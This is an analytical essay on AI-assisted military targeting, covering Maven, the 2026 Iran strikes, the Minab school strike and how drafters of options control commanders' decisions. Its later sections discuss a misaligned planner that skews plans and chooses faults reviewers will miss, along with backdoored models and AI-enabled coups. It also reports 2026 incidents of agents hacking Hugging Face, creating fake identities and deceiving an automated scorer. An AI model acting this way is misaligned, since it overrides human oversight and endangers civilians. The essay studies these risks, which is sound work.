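The strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 is one of the few cases in which Maven's role is known. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was aimed at it. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Helicopters killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

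Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on. By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, a human then mistakenly treated the people in it as a threat. But the commander would probably never have considered the vehicle if Maven had not found it. A better detector can therefore lead to a wrongful strike by giving a hurried commander another possible target to judge.

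The book also reports that the first Maven models recognised fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. These figures measure object recognition by early software, not error rates for strikes in Somalia or later in Iran.

American officials first publicly tied Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said it had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. That acknowledgement does not establish whether Maven found the target of the strike that killed him or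 whether whoever approved it overlooked a warning.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. A White House count dated 8 April, which Klare reports as covering the first 38 days, put the total at more than 13,000, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Those three groups make up less than two-fifths of the total. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the campaign reached 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, which would mean a faster pace. The White House's 38-day period is safer for calculating the pace because it is exact.

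If the force struck 1,000 targets on the first day and 12,000 over the next 37, the later average was about 324 a day. A single approver working around the clock could have spent about four and a half minutes on each target. Three reviewers on duty at all times could have spent ten minutes on each, with about a quarter of their time free, so the total of 13,000 does not prove that anyone rushed. The first day's total was more than three times the later daily average, but planners had longer to prepare for that day.

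These averages leave out targets that approvers considered and refused, so the workload was heavier than they suggest. The kind of target also matters. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor was using it against Iran. In military doctrine, "dynamic" targeting deals with targets that appear too late for full preparation. Kurilla may have meant that the system could handle over a thousand of these a day, or he may only have meant that it worked quickly.

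Even if officers carefully reviewed every target, they could judge whether a given site was a radar station, but not whether destroying 13,000 targets would end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### What officials have said about approval

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee. "AI is not making lethal decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI helped staff get through large amounts of data quickly but that humans had the final say over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

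No published account contradicts this as a description of who has the authority to order a strike. But it can be true almost regardless of how carefully that person reviews the strike. In the earlier warehouse example, both colonels made a human decision, even though one read only the title.

The public record of the Iran campaign does not appear to include an approval rate, a count of rejected nominations, an average review time, or the ranks of the officers who approved most of the strikes. Kurilla said that having more data meant more people were needed to review and approve targets. Central Command had meanwhile lost most of its civilian-harm team, but the size of its whole reviewing staff during the war is not public.

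Outside experts have mostly described a risk. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Two former military lawyers raised similar concerns with Lyngaas. Cory Simpson, who advised US Special Operations Command, said AI was vastly increasing the speed at which commanders and staff had to work. Gary Corn, who advised the Joint Chiefs, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. None of these informed opinions includes a measurement of what reviewers did in this war.

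### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 dead in April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. A Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Klare gives a total of over 170.

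CNN cited Iranian state media as reporting that at least 168 children were killed. But *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 as the number of civilians killed. CNN may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

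NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown walls finished by 2017. The reported age may be approximate, or the image may have lacked detail.

Investigators' explanations have changed. In early March, they provisionally blamed "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Officials told the New York Times that month that the mistake was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Its sources also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less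 time to finalise targets.

The March statement and the later findings can both be right, because software can work as designed while its users trust it to do something it does not do. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

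It is less clear whether AI put the school on the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but in the next sentence says the school was added to an "AI-generated target list". The military had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, so it could have reached the list without AI.

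This account comes entirely from leaks. The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that a separate intelligence review was late. In October, Bloomberg's sources said the main report had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though its conclusion is more about whether the attack was lawful than how staff reviewed the target.

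### Why stale data passes a human check

The Minab case closely resembles the hypothetical one in which analysts vetted a warehouse before a clinic moved in. A reviewer can follow every step of the targeting process and still approve such a target, because the steps mostly compare one part of the military's information with another.

Suppose the database lists a school as a barracks. The target folder repeats the classification. The validation board asks whether barracks are lawful targets under the commander's guidance, and they are. The no-strike list does not protect the school because nobody has added it. Specialists estimate civilian deaths as if the building were full of soldiers. Before launch, the crew confirms that the coordinates match those in the folder. All these checks depend on the same old database entry, so their agreement is not strong confirmation that the building is a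 barracks.

Three reviewers who each had an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing the error would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they consult only the folder, they will all miss it every time, and so would a fourth reviewer with the same folder.

Targeting errors like these can happen without AI. An American strike in Somalia in April 2018 killed a woman and a child, and a Pentagon investigation obtained by The Intercept (2023) found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. The published account does not mention AI. Corn, the former legal adviser, made the same point about Iran, saying that humans and AI are both only as good as their data, so a commander or the commander's advisers have to know where the intelligence came from.

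AI can still make stale data more dangerous. Software that turns old records into strike options in seconds leaves people less time to remember the note from 2019. It can also show a wrong classification on a live map next to fresh drone detections, where the classification may look just as current.

The same software could also catch such errors. After the Minab strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Nobody has published a test of them. A tool that read only the main database would have found a consistent record of a military site. To catch the error in Minab, it would have needed the analysts' notes from the other system or a newer photograph, and someone would have needed time to act on the warning before launch. A much simpler program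 could have blocked strikes on any target whose newest image was several years old until someone obtained a more recent one.

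## How whoever drafts the options shapes the decision

Other people or programs supply the options a commander chooses from and the facts the commander relies on. An American database still listed the school in Minab as a military site, so even an officer who reasoned carefully from that entry could approve an attack on children.

In his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, the political scientist Herbert Simon described a decision as a conclusion drawn from decision premises, which are the facts, options and criteria that a decision-maker reasons from. "The bridge can carry tanks" is a factual premise, and "losing ten vehicles is acceptable" is a value premise. In a large organisation, other people supply most of the decision-maker's premises. If the intelligence staff report that the bridge can carry tanks, and the planners offer two plans that both cross it, the commander will send tanks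 over the bridge even though no one ordered the commander to use it.

Simon wanted organisations to arrange their work so that knowledge is "brought to bear at the point where the decision is made" (quoted in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, a 2023 study of decision aids). In a headquarters, most of that knowledge can reach the commander only as a summary. In *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), March and Simon call it "uncertainty absorption" when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence. The recipient can still check whether a report contradicts itself or other reports, but beyond that has to judge the sender. The people who summarise the evidence therefore gain influence over the decision.

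Commanders need their staff to filter information, because nobody can watch two days of drone video before each decision and a staff that reported every doubt would be useless. But the commander still needs to hear the doubts that could change the decision.

### From radio signals to "likely command post"

Suppose receivers record 46 short radio transmissions over two nights. The signals come from somewhere inside an oval 600 metres long, which contains a farmhouse and two other buildings. A drone films vans with tall antennas stopping at the farmhouse. Several programs then turn these recordings into an entry on a target list.

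| Step | What the next step receives | What the commander can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares the signals with known radios | "Military radio, 80%" | That the next best match was an ambulance radio |
| Software picks the likeliest building | "Signals from farmhouse" | That the oval contains two other buildings |
| Software classifies the vans | "Military vans, 80%" | That the markings on the vans were too blurred to read |
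| Software combines the clues | "Command post, 94%" | Whether it was right to treat the clues as independent |
| A language model writes a summary | "Likely command post, high confidence" | The percentage, and what "high" means |
| Staff copy the entry to the target list | "Command post" | That there was any doubt |

Suppose the software starts from even odds, and each clue on its own makes a command post four times as likely as an ambulance station, which is 80 per cent. If the clues are independent, the software can multiply them to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But an ambulance service would have both radios and vans with antennas, so the vans add little to the evidence from the radio signals. The right figure is closer to 80 per cent, which means the chance that the building is an ambulance station is about one in five, not the one in 17 implied by the software's figure.

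If the headquarters uses "high confidence" for anything above 90 per cent, the farmhouse gets that label only because the software treated the clues as independent. A commander who reads the summary has no way to know this.

The term "high confidence" is also ambiguous. It might mean that a farmhouse is almost certainly a command post, or that the evidence is good enough to call it a likely one. *How to communicate uncertainty*, a guide from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, says that some readers take "likely" to mean a 60 per cent chance and others 30 per cent. It adds that people who hear "likely" from several sources sometimes take it to mean "very likely". A commander might likewise grow more confident after seeing the farmhouse on a map and in the target folder, then hearing about it in a briefing, even though all three repeat the same calculation.

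Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, draw on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates to argue that analysts should aim to assess uncertainty, since they often cannot remove it. *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge can have negative value if it makes the recipient too confident. An honest summary of the farmhouse can be short: "80 per cent command post, otherwise probably an ambulance station; markings on vans not yet read." It also shows the commander that the obvious next step is to ask for a better picture of the vans.

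### When a superior follows a subordinate

A commander who lacks the evidence still has the right to refuse, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why that right may have little effect. In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. Their interests only partly overlap, since the subordinate may prefer a project that takes less effort or helps the subordinate's career. The subordinate recommends a project, and the superior can always choose a different one.

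The superior overrules the subordinate only when the superior knows enough to judge the projects and prefers a different one. A superior who knows too little to judge them approves the recommendation, because picking another project blindly would probably be worse. The superior then keeps formal authority (the right to decide), but the subordinate has real authority.

Suppose a commander with full information would reject 20 per cent of a staff's plans. A commander who has time to understand only half of them, and approves the rest, will refuse about 10 in every 100 and approve 10 unsuitable ones. If plans arrive ten times as fast and the commander understands only 5 per cent of them, he or she will refuse about one in 100 and approve 19 unsuitable ones, under the same regulations and with the commander's signature still on every approved plan.

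Overload is only one way to lose control. In the model, the superior also studies the projects less when the subordinate becomes better at finding good ones. The table compares a staff that finds a workable plan for half of its missions with software that always has one. In both cases, 90 per cent of the plans suit the commander, who chooses how much to study by weighing the expected benefit against the effort. (The exact numbers depend on an assumption about how quickly that effort becomes costly.)

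| Per 1,000 missions | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Commander knows enough to choose the plan | 550 | 100 |
| Commander follows the recommendation | 225 | 900 |
| Unsuitable plans among those recommendations | About 23 | 90 |
| Missions without a plan | 225 | 0 |
| Missions with a suitable plan | About 753 | 910 |

The commander gets more suitable plans with the software, so studying fewer plans is reasonable. But the commander makes an informed choice in only a tenth of missions and approves about four times as many unsuitable plans. The comparison favours the software partly because an unsuitable plan is no worse than no plan in the model, although a plan that would bomb an ambulance station is much worse.

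Aghion and Tirole describe one way a superior who cannot judge a proposal can still use the right to refuse it. If one of the possible projects would do real damage, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that shows the proposal is not that one. This works only with hard information, which the recipient can verify, such as a readable photograph of the vans. The words "high confidence" are soft information, and asking the software to repeat them would not help the commander.

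### Take it or leave it

So far the commander's problem has been a lack of information. But even a commander who understands a plan perfectly may have to accept it if there is no alternative.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse this kind of power in local votes on public spending. An official proposes a school budget, for example, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. In Oregon, the fallback depended on what each school district had spent around 1916, which could be far too little. An official who wants the biggest possible budget can therefore propose much more than most voters want, as long as a majority prefers it to the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal call this agenda control, and note that the official may sincerely believe the schools need the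 money.

The same reasoning applies to a commander who is offered only one plan. Suppose each plan has a position on a line that measures its aggressiveness. The commander wants a plan at 0 and considers plans worse the further they are from 0 in either direction. Having no plan is as bad as a plan at 10. One drafter, a staff or a program, submits a single plan, and nobody has time to write another.

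A drafter who wants 7 submits a plan at 7. The commander would prefer something much less aggressive but approves it because 7 is better than no plan. A drafter who wants 12 submits a plan at 10, because the commander would rather have no plan than 12 and finds 10 just acceptable. The commander's right to refuse lowers the second plan from 12 to 10 but doesn't change the first, and it brings neither plan close to what the commander wanted.

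Aghion and Tirole quote Simon's 1951 definition of authority, in which a worker lets a boss choose what the worker does, but only within an "area of acceptance". Here the subordinate chooses instead, picking a point within the commander's area of acceptance, which runs from minus 10 to 10.

In software, a preference for 7 can be a setting, such as the weight that the Zhengzhou planner puts on lost aircraft. An engineer who sets that weight low makes the tool favour aggressive plans, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

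### How time pressure strengthens the drafter

The drafter's power depends on what would happen if the commander rejected the options. If there is plenty of time, the staff can write another plan. Near the deadline, the only alternative is to have no plan, which becomes more dangerous as the enemy gets closer.

| If the commander refuses | How bad that is | Result if the drafter wants 7 | Result if the drafter wants 12 |
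|---|---|---|---|
| The staff write their own plan at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| There is no plan, but the enemy is a day away | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| There is no plan, and the enemy attacks within the hour | 15 | 7 | 12 |

The commander has the same preferences and the same right to refuse in all three rows. In the last row, even the drafter who wants 12 gets exactly 12.

Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be better off if the official is allowed to raise some tax without asking them. This gives voters a tolerable fallback, so the official can no longer threaten them with having no schools at all. A headquarters could use the same idea. Suppose a standing order lets units hold their positions and defend themselves without a new plan, and the commander considers this as bad as a plan at 4. A drafter who wants 7 then has to lower the proposal to 4. By giving up some control over what units do by default,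 the commander gains more control over the plan.

Urgency also makes it reasonable to check less. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can delay a project to investigate it, but loses its benefits in the meantime. If the chance of finding the answer is the same in every hour of checking, and future benefits count as much as present ones, their result reduces to a simple rule. The superior should approve immediately, without any check, when:

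Hours the plan will be useful ≤ average hours needed to check it × (share of plans that are suitable ÷ share that are not)

Suppose 80 per cent of plans are suitable and a check takes two hours on average. The limit is 2 × (80 ÷ 20), or eight hours. A commander whose plan will be useful for only six hours should therefore sign it unread, even though one plan in five is unsuitable.

That rule assumes that an unsuitable plan does neither good nor harm. If it does as much harm each hour as a suitable plan does good, the limit in the example falls from eight hours to three. If it does three times as much harm, the limit falls to half an hour. So an urgent deadline can justify signing a supply plan unread without justifying the same for a strike near an ambulance station.

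### Padding the list

Commanders usually ask for several options so that they aren't limited to accepting or rejecting a single one. Staffs have long gotten around this by presenting the plan they prefer alongside plans nobody would choose, like the throwaway options Brender described.

A drafter who wants 7 on the line could add plans at 11 and minus 9. The commander compares all three and picks 7. The briefing takes longer and the commander appears to have made a choice, but the result is the same as if the drafter had submitted only the plan at 7.

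The order of the options can matter as well. Simon argued that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He called this satisficing, and *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) counts it among his main contributions. A tired commander who satisfices may stop at the first acceptable plan, so a drafter who lists the plan at 7 first can get it approved even if there is a plan at 2 further down.

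Software can pad a list without anyone intending it. If the prompt demands three distinct plans and the model finds only one good approach, it may add two weak plans. It can also produce hundreds of near copies, as may have happened in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial. The commander's best choice among three hundred plans between 6.5 and 7.5 is 6.5, while a list of just two plans, at 7 and minus 2, lets the commander choose minus 2.

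A commander can test for padding by asking in what circumstances each rejected plan would be the best one. A staff that took an alternative seriously will have an answer, such as "if the bridge is down". A language model will probably produce an answer even for a bad plan, so the commander would need to see the plan simulated with the bridge down.

### Human staffs have always done this

All of this was true of headquarters long before AI. Simon wrote about human administrators, and the economists about managers and school officials. A chief of staff who decides which papers reach a general has agenda control, and a general who trusts that officer may approve almost everything the officer sends. It would be wrong to compare AI drafters with an ideal staff that hides nothing and has no preferences.

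AI's speed could give commanders more time to review drafts. In DASH-2, staff took about 16 minutes to produce their drafts, while software took only seconds. If a decision is due in 20 minutes, the commander has four minutes to review the staff's draft and nearly all 20 to review the software's. But superiors may respond by shortening the deadline. If they expect a decision in four minutes, the commander has no more time to review than before, and the staff have no time to write an alternative. Without an alternative to fall back on, the commander has less power to refuse the software's draft.

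AI drafters are also more likely to make the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose ten headquarters each write a plan, and each drafter has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking that a type of bridge cannot carry tanks. If the ten staffs work independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one makes the mistake, but almost no chance that all ten do, so a neighbouring headquarters may notice and warn the others. If all ten use the same software and it makes the same error everywhere, there is a 5 per cent chance that every plan is wrong and a 95 per cent chance that none is. The average number of faulty plans is the same. The shared error is rarer, but when it happens no headquarters has a correct plan for comparison, and all ten may send tanks to weak bridges at the same time. Real staffs are less independent than this, since officers attend the same schools and read the same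 manuals. Shared software is also easier to fix once someone finds the mistake, because one correction covers all ten headquarters.

Commanders can learn how far to trust a particular person. After six months, a general may know that the intelligence chief overestimates enemy armour and adjust for it. This is harder with an AI program, because an update may change its typical errors overnight. But testers can run a program on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it, which they cannot do with an intelligence chief.

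A staff officer who hides a serious doubt may face an inquiry and lose his career if people die, which is a real reason to speak up. But career concerns can also make officers less candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, career benefits are among the reasons a subordinate recommends a project that is wrong for the superior. In the model, a subordinate also withholds information that would help the superior investigate when he expects to gain more from getting his own way than from a well-informed superior's choice. An officer who wants to lead an attack, for example, might not mention a report that makes it look unwise.

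Software has no career to advance or protect, whether or not it could have other aims. The people who build and buy it do have careers and commercial interests, but they are far removed from the decision. A commander can ask the major who wrote a bad plan what went wrong, while the engineer who set one of the software's weights two years earlier may never learn that the plan existed.

It is much easier to ask software for more options than to ask a staff. A commander who sends a staff back for a fourth option at two in the morning deprives tired people of sleep and implies that their work was poor, whereas asking a program takes seconds and offends nobody. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates also put less effort into finding good projects if they expect their superior to overrule them, so a wise superior may let minor disagreements pass. A commander has less reason to do so with software,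 because rejecting a program's proposals does not reduce the effort that goes into its next plan.

Software and human analysts are more evenly matched when a commander asks for evidence. A well-designed system could link the words "command post" to all 46 radio recordings and the blurred pictures of the vans, which is more than most officers could produce from memory. But if the developers did not save those links, a language model can still generate a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the software reached its score. A human analyst may also invent reasons afterwards, but can remember hesitating and may say so if a commander asks what worried them.

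AI therefore gives commanders some ways to regain control that take little effort and were not available with human staffs. Commanders have to use these methods, though, and a headquarters that has shortened its deadlines and cut its staff to match the software's speed will find that hard.

### When competing drafters help

Romer and Rosenthal attribute the official's power to the absence of rival proposals. Adding a second drafter is the obvious remedy, but how much this helps depends on what the second drafter wants.

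Suppose plans lie on a scale where the commander's preferred plan is at 0. If one drafter submits a plan at 7, the commander gains nothing from a second drafter who submits one at 12, or from a second copy of the same model that also submits 7. A second drafter with the opposite bias helps much more. If it submits a plan at minus 4, the commander can choose that one, which is closer to 0. Two human teams that know what the commander wants might do better still. The team that wants 7 would rather submit a plan at 3 than lose to one at minus 4. The other team could respond with minus 2, and each would keep moving towards the commander's position to avoid losing. Software that just submits its highest-scoring plan will not adjust in this way unless its developers design it to.

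The commander also has to tell which plan is closer to 0. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters understand the proposals, but a commander who sees only two confident summaries may not. Rival drafters can help if each can see the other's evidence and has a reason to criticise it. A second team that wants its own plan chosen is likely to show the commander the pictures of the vans and point out that nobody has read the markings.

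Rival teams that use the same database will repeat its errors, just as reviewers do when they all consult the same target folder. At least one team needs its own source of facts, such as recent photographs or contact with people in the area.

Both drafts must also be ready before the deadline and reach the commander intact. If a chief of staff or a ranking program reduces them to one recommendation, that person or program controls the agenda. The Army teaches commanders to write their own separate mission analysis, which avoids this problem because nobody can filter out what the commander wrote.

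All of this takes people and time, so a headquarters cannot assign two teams to each of 1,000 targets a day. It could assign two teams only to plans that would be hard to reverse or could kill many civilians, and to the settings and criteria that determine all the other plans.

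## What changes if the planning system has aims of its own

The known faults of military planning software look like accidents, such as an engineer's mistake in an algorithm or a database that nobody updated. Some AI safety researchers worry about a different kind of failure, which they call misalignment, in which a system's plans favour a result that its developers and users never wanted.

Nominal approval makes the worry more serious, because it would let such a system direct forces without seizing control of anything. The argument has five premises:

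1. A planning system drafts most of the plans that a headquarters considers.
2. The approvers refuse almost none of the plans and would miss most of the bad ones.
3. Units carry out an approved plan because it is the commander's order.
4. The system has an aim that conflicts with the commander's, and the aim persists from one plan to the next.
5. The system can draft plans that serve this aim and still look acceptable.

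If all five conditions hold, the system's aim shapes what the forces do, even though the system has never disobeyed an order, broken into a network or fired a weapon.

### What the premises need

Nominal approval leaves the commander with little control over plans, but no one in particular gains that control. Old data, software settings and staff habits skew different plans in different directions, whereas a planning system with a persistent aim would skew many of them in the same direction.

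A planning system has an aim in this sense if its plans keep tending towards some result and it adapts when something blocks one way of reaching that result. It need not be conscious or have desires. A planner whose engineers put too little weight on lost aircraft has a bias rather than an aim, because it will not adjust its plans to suit whoever is reviewing them.

The aim has to persist across plans to have much effect, because one slightly skewed plan usually changes little unless it starts a war. The aim can persist without memory. Even if a headquarters drafts each plan in a separate session, every session runs a copy of the same model, so a tendency acquired in training could appear in all of them until the developers retrain or replace the model.

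Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a closely related risk, which it calls "decision sabotage", in which a model used widely in a government would shape the information and ideas that reach important officials to serve its own interests. Anthropic expects that the model would have to choose strategically what to show people, across many interactions, without this becoming obvious. It had found no consistent aims of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and considered that largely sufficient to rule out the risk.

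That reasoning is weaker for a planning tool than for a general assistant. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's next report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that misalignment limited to certain contexts is much less dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. The model might be misaligned in a context where it has the leverage to gain a lot. If a tendency appeared only when a model drafted plans for a large headquarters, it could escape most tests and still affect every plan the model drafted there.

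An adversary could also plant the aim by tampering with a model so that it behaves differently in certain situations. Anthropic knew of no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely, but said that its limited view of how governments use its models made realistic testing harder.

A planning system with aims of its own would need considerable skill to produce plans that look acceptable, because it would have to predict what a particular reviewer notices. Current models may not be good at this. In the MA-Bench tests of mission analysis, language models were especially poor at anticipating what a commander would need to know.

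### Accidental and chosen errors

Studies of how well people catch errors usually use errors that arose by accident or that the researchers planted or assigned at random. In the West Point study, for example, the advice about an aircraft was wrong at random, and nobody had picked out the errors that cadets were most likely to accept.

Suppose a reviewer catches 84 per cent of accidental faults. The other 16 per cent look fine to this reviewer, perhaps because spotting them takes knowledge the reviewer lacks. If a system could predict perfectly which faults the reviewer would miss and produced only those, the reviewer would catch none. If its predictions were less accurate, three-quarters of its faults might be ones the reviewer can't see, and the reviewer would catch at most 25 per cent. The detection rate would fall even though the reviewer was as skilled and careful as before, so the 84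 per cent rate for accidental faults doesn't measure protection against faults the system chooses.

A second reviewer with the same training and target folder might not help much, but the system could not easily predict how an officer with a separate source of information would react.

This kind of selection can also happen when the planning system has no aims of its own. If developers train a model on past approvals, they reward every draft that reviewers accepted, including the faulty ones. The faults that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. A headquarters therefore has reason to care about the difference even if it considers a misaligned planner far-fetched. No published experiment appears to have compared how often military reviewers catch the two kinds of error.

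Deliberate errors have to serve the planning system's aim, so they can form a pattern that accidental errors often lack. Suppose a force repeatedly chooses between a northern and a southern route that are equally good on average. A planner with no preference would pick the northern route about 500 times in 1,000. If the system picks it 560 times, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 sets of 1,000 choices. No single plan would look wrong, so only someone who compared all 1,000 would notice. The cause might still be innocent, such as an outdated map, and the comparison works only for choices that ought to balance out.

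### What would limit such a system

Even an inattentive commander would reject a plan to bomb an ally. Like any drafter, the system could change plans only within the range that approvers accept, so it could skew a campaign slightly much more easily than it could start an outrageous one. Such small changes might be enough if the system's aim is to prolong a war, but useless if its aim requires a dramatic step.

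A human approver has also stopped an AI agent that was trying to win approval. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved. The project's human maintainer refused the code. This is a single case, and the maintainer was free to say no and had no superior demanding a quick answer.

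Subordinates provide another check. A pilot who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks can call back before releasing a bomb, and a battalion commander told to leave a bridge unguarded will probably ask why. This check works best when individual orders are strange, and less well when each order looks normal and only the pattern is wrong, or when drones replace the pilot.

Physical supply limits what any plan can do. A plan cannot create fuel or shells, and moving ammunition to another region takes drivers, depots and days of work. The move also leaves records in other systems and may annoy a logistics officer who was counting on the ammunition.

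Users can also see at least some of the results, and they will stop trusting a planner whose attacks keep failing. But plans fail in war for many reasons, and a commander could easily blame the enemy for a failure that the planner caused. If the same software assesses the damage after each strike, it also influences what the commander believes about the results.

A rival system could also expose a skewed plan by proposing a better one, unless both run on the same model.

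### Gradual loss of influence and deliberate seizure of power

Humans could lose control of military decisions even without a misaligned planner. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that current trends and incentives could gradually erode human influence over society's main systems, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any overtly hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, spread across many actors, and lacking a single defining event.

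In a headquarters, the steps might be a shorter deadline, a smaller staff and a broader category of pre-approved targets. Each could be a reasonable response to an enemy doing the same. After several years, the officers might be unable to plan without the software, though nobody had chosen that outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An army could also reverse some of these steps after a disaster, as long as it still had people who knew how to do the work.

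Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine the opposite case, in which a few people intend the outcome from the start. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects most likely to attempt a coup. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI could do much of their work, and senior officials might have exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning. The planning tools tested in public fall well short of that.

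With a misaligned planner or a gradual loss of human influence, the danger of nominal approval is that the leader cannot meaningfully refuse a plan. In a coup, the leader knows what the plans are for, and the approvals that matter are those of lower-ranking officers, who could stop the attempt by refusing. If these officers sign whatever the software sends them, the leader no longer has to persuade them.

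Software might also refuse, but governments sometimes want it to refuse less often. Anthropic built a version of Claude for classified work, lightly trained to turn down fewer requests. In the February report, Anthropic saw little or no change in its measures of deception and sabotage. But the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what the company had intended. These results give some reassurance about the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, but much less about the risk of officials misusing it.

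Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Both measures would also help against a misaligned planning system. They would do less to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, because a headquarters can become dependent on several honest systems as easily as on one.

A coup carried out with AI could also lead to a takeover by the AI itself. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power through AI would have to trust it, since they could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power.

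### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed many cases of AI agents doing things nobody had authorised. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. In its technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called the actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

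Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research estimated that about 700 agents took part. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the agents disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, but they did so to deceive an automated scorer, not people. Their goal was to do well on a task that humans had given them. This shows agents can try to pass a check dishonestly, but it is weak evidence of an aim that would carry over to other tasks.

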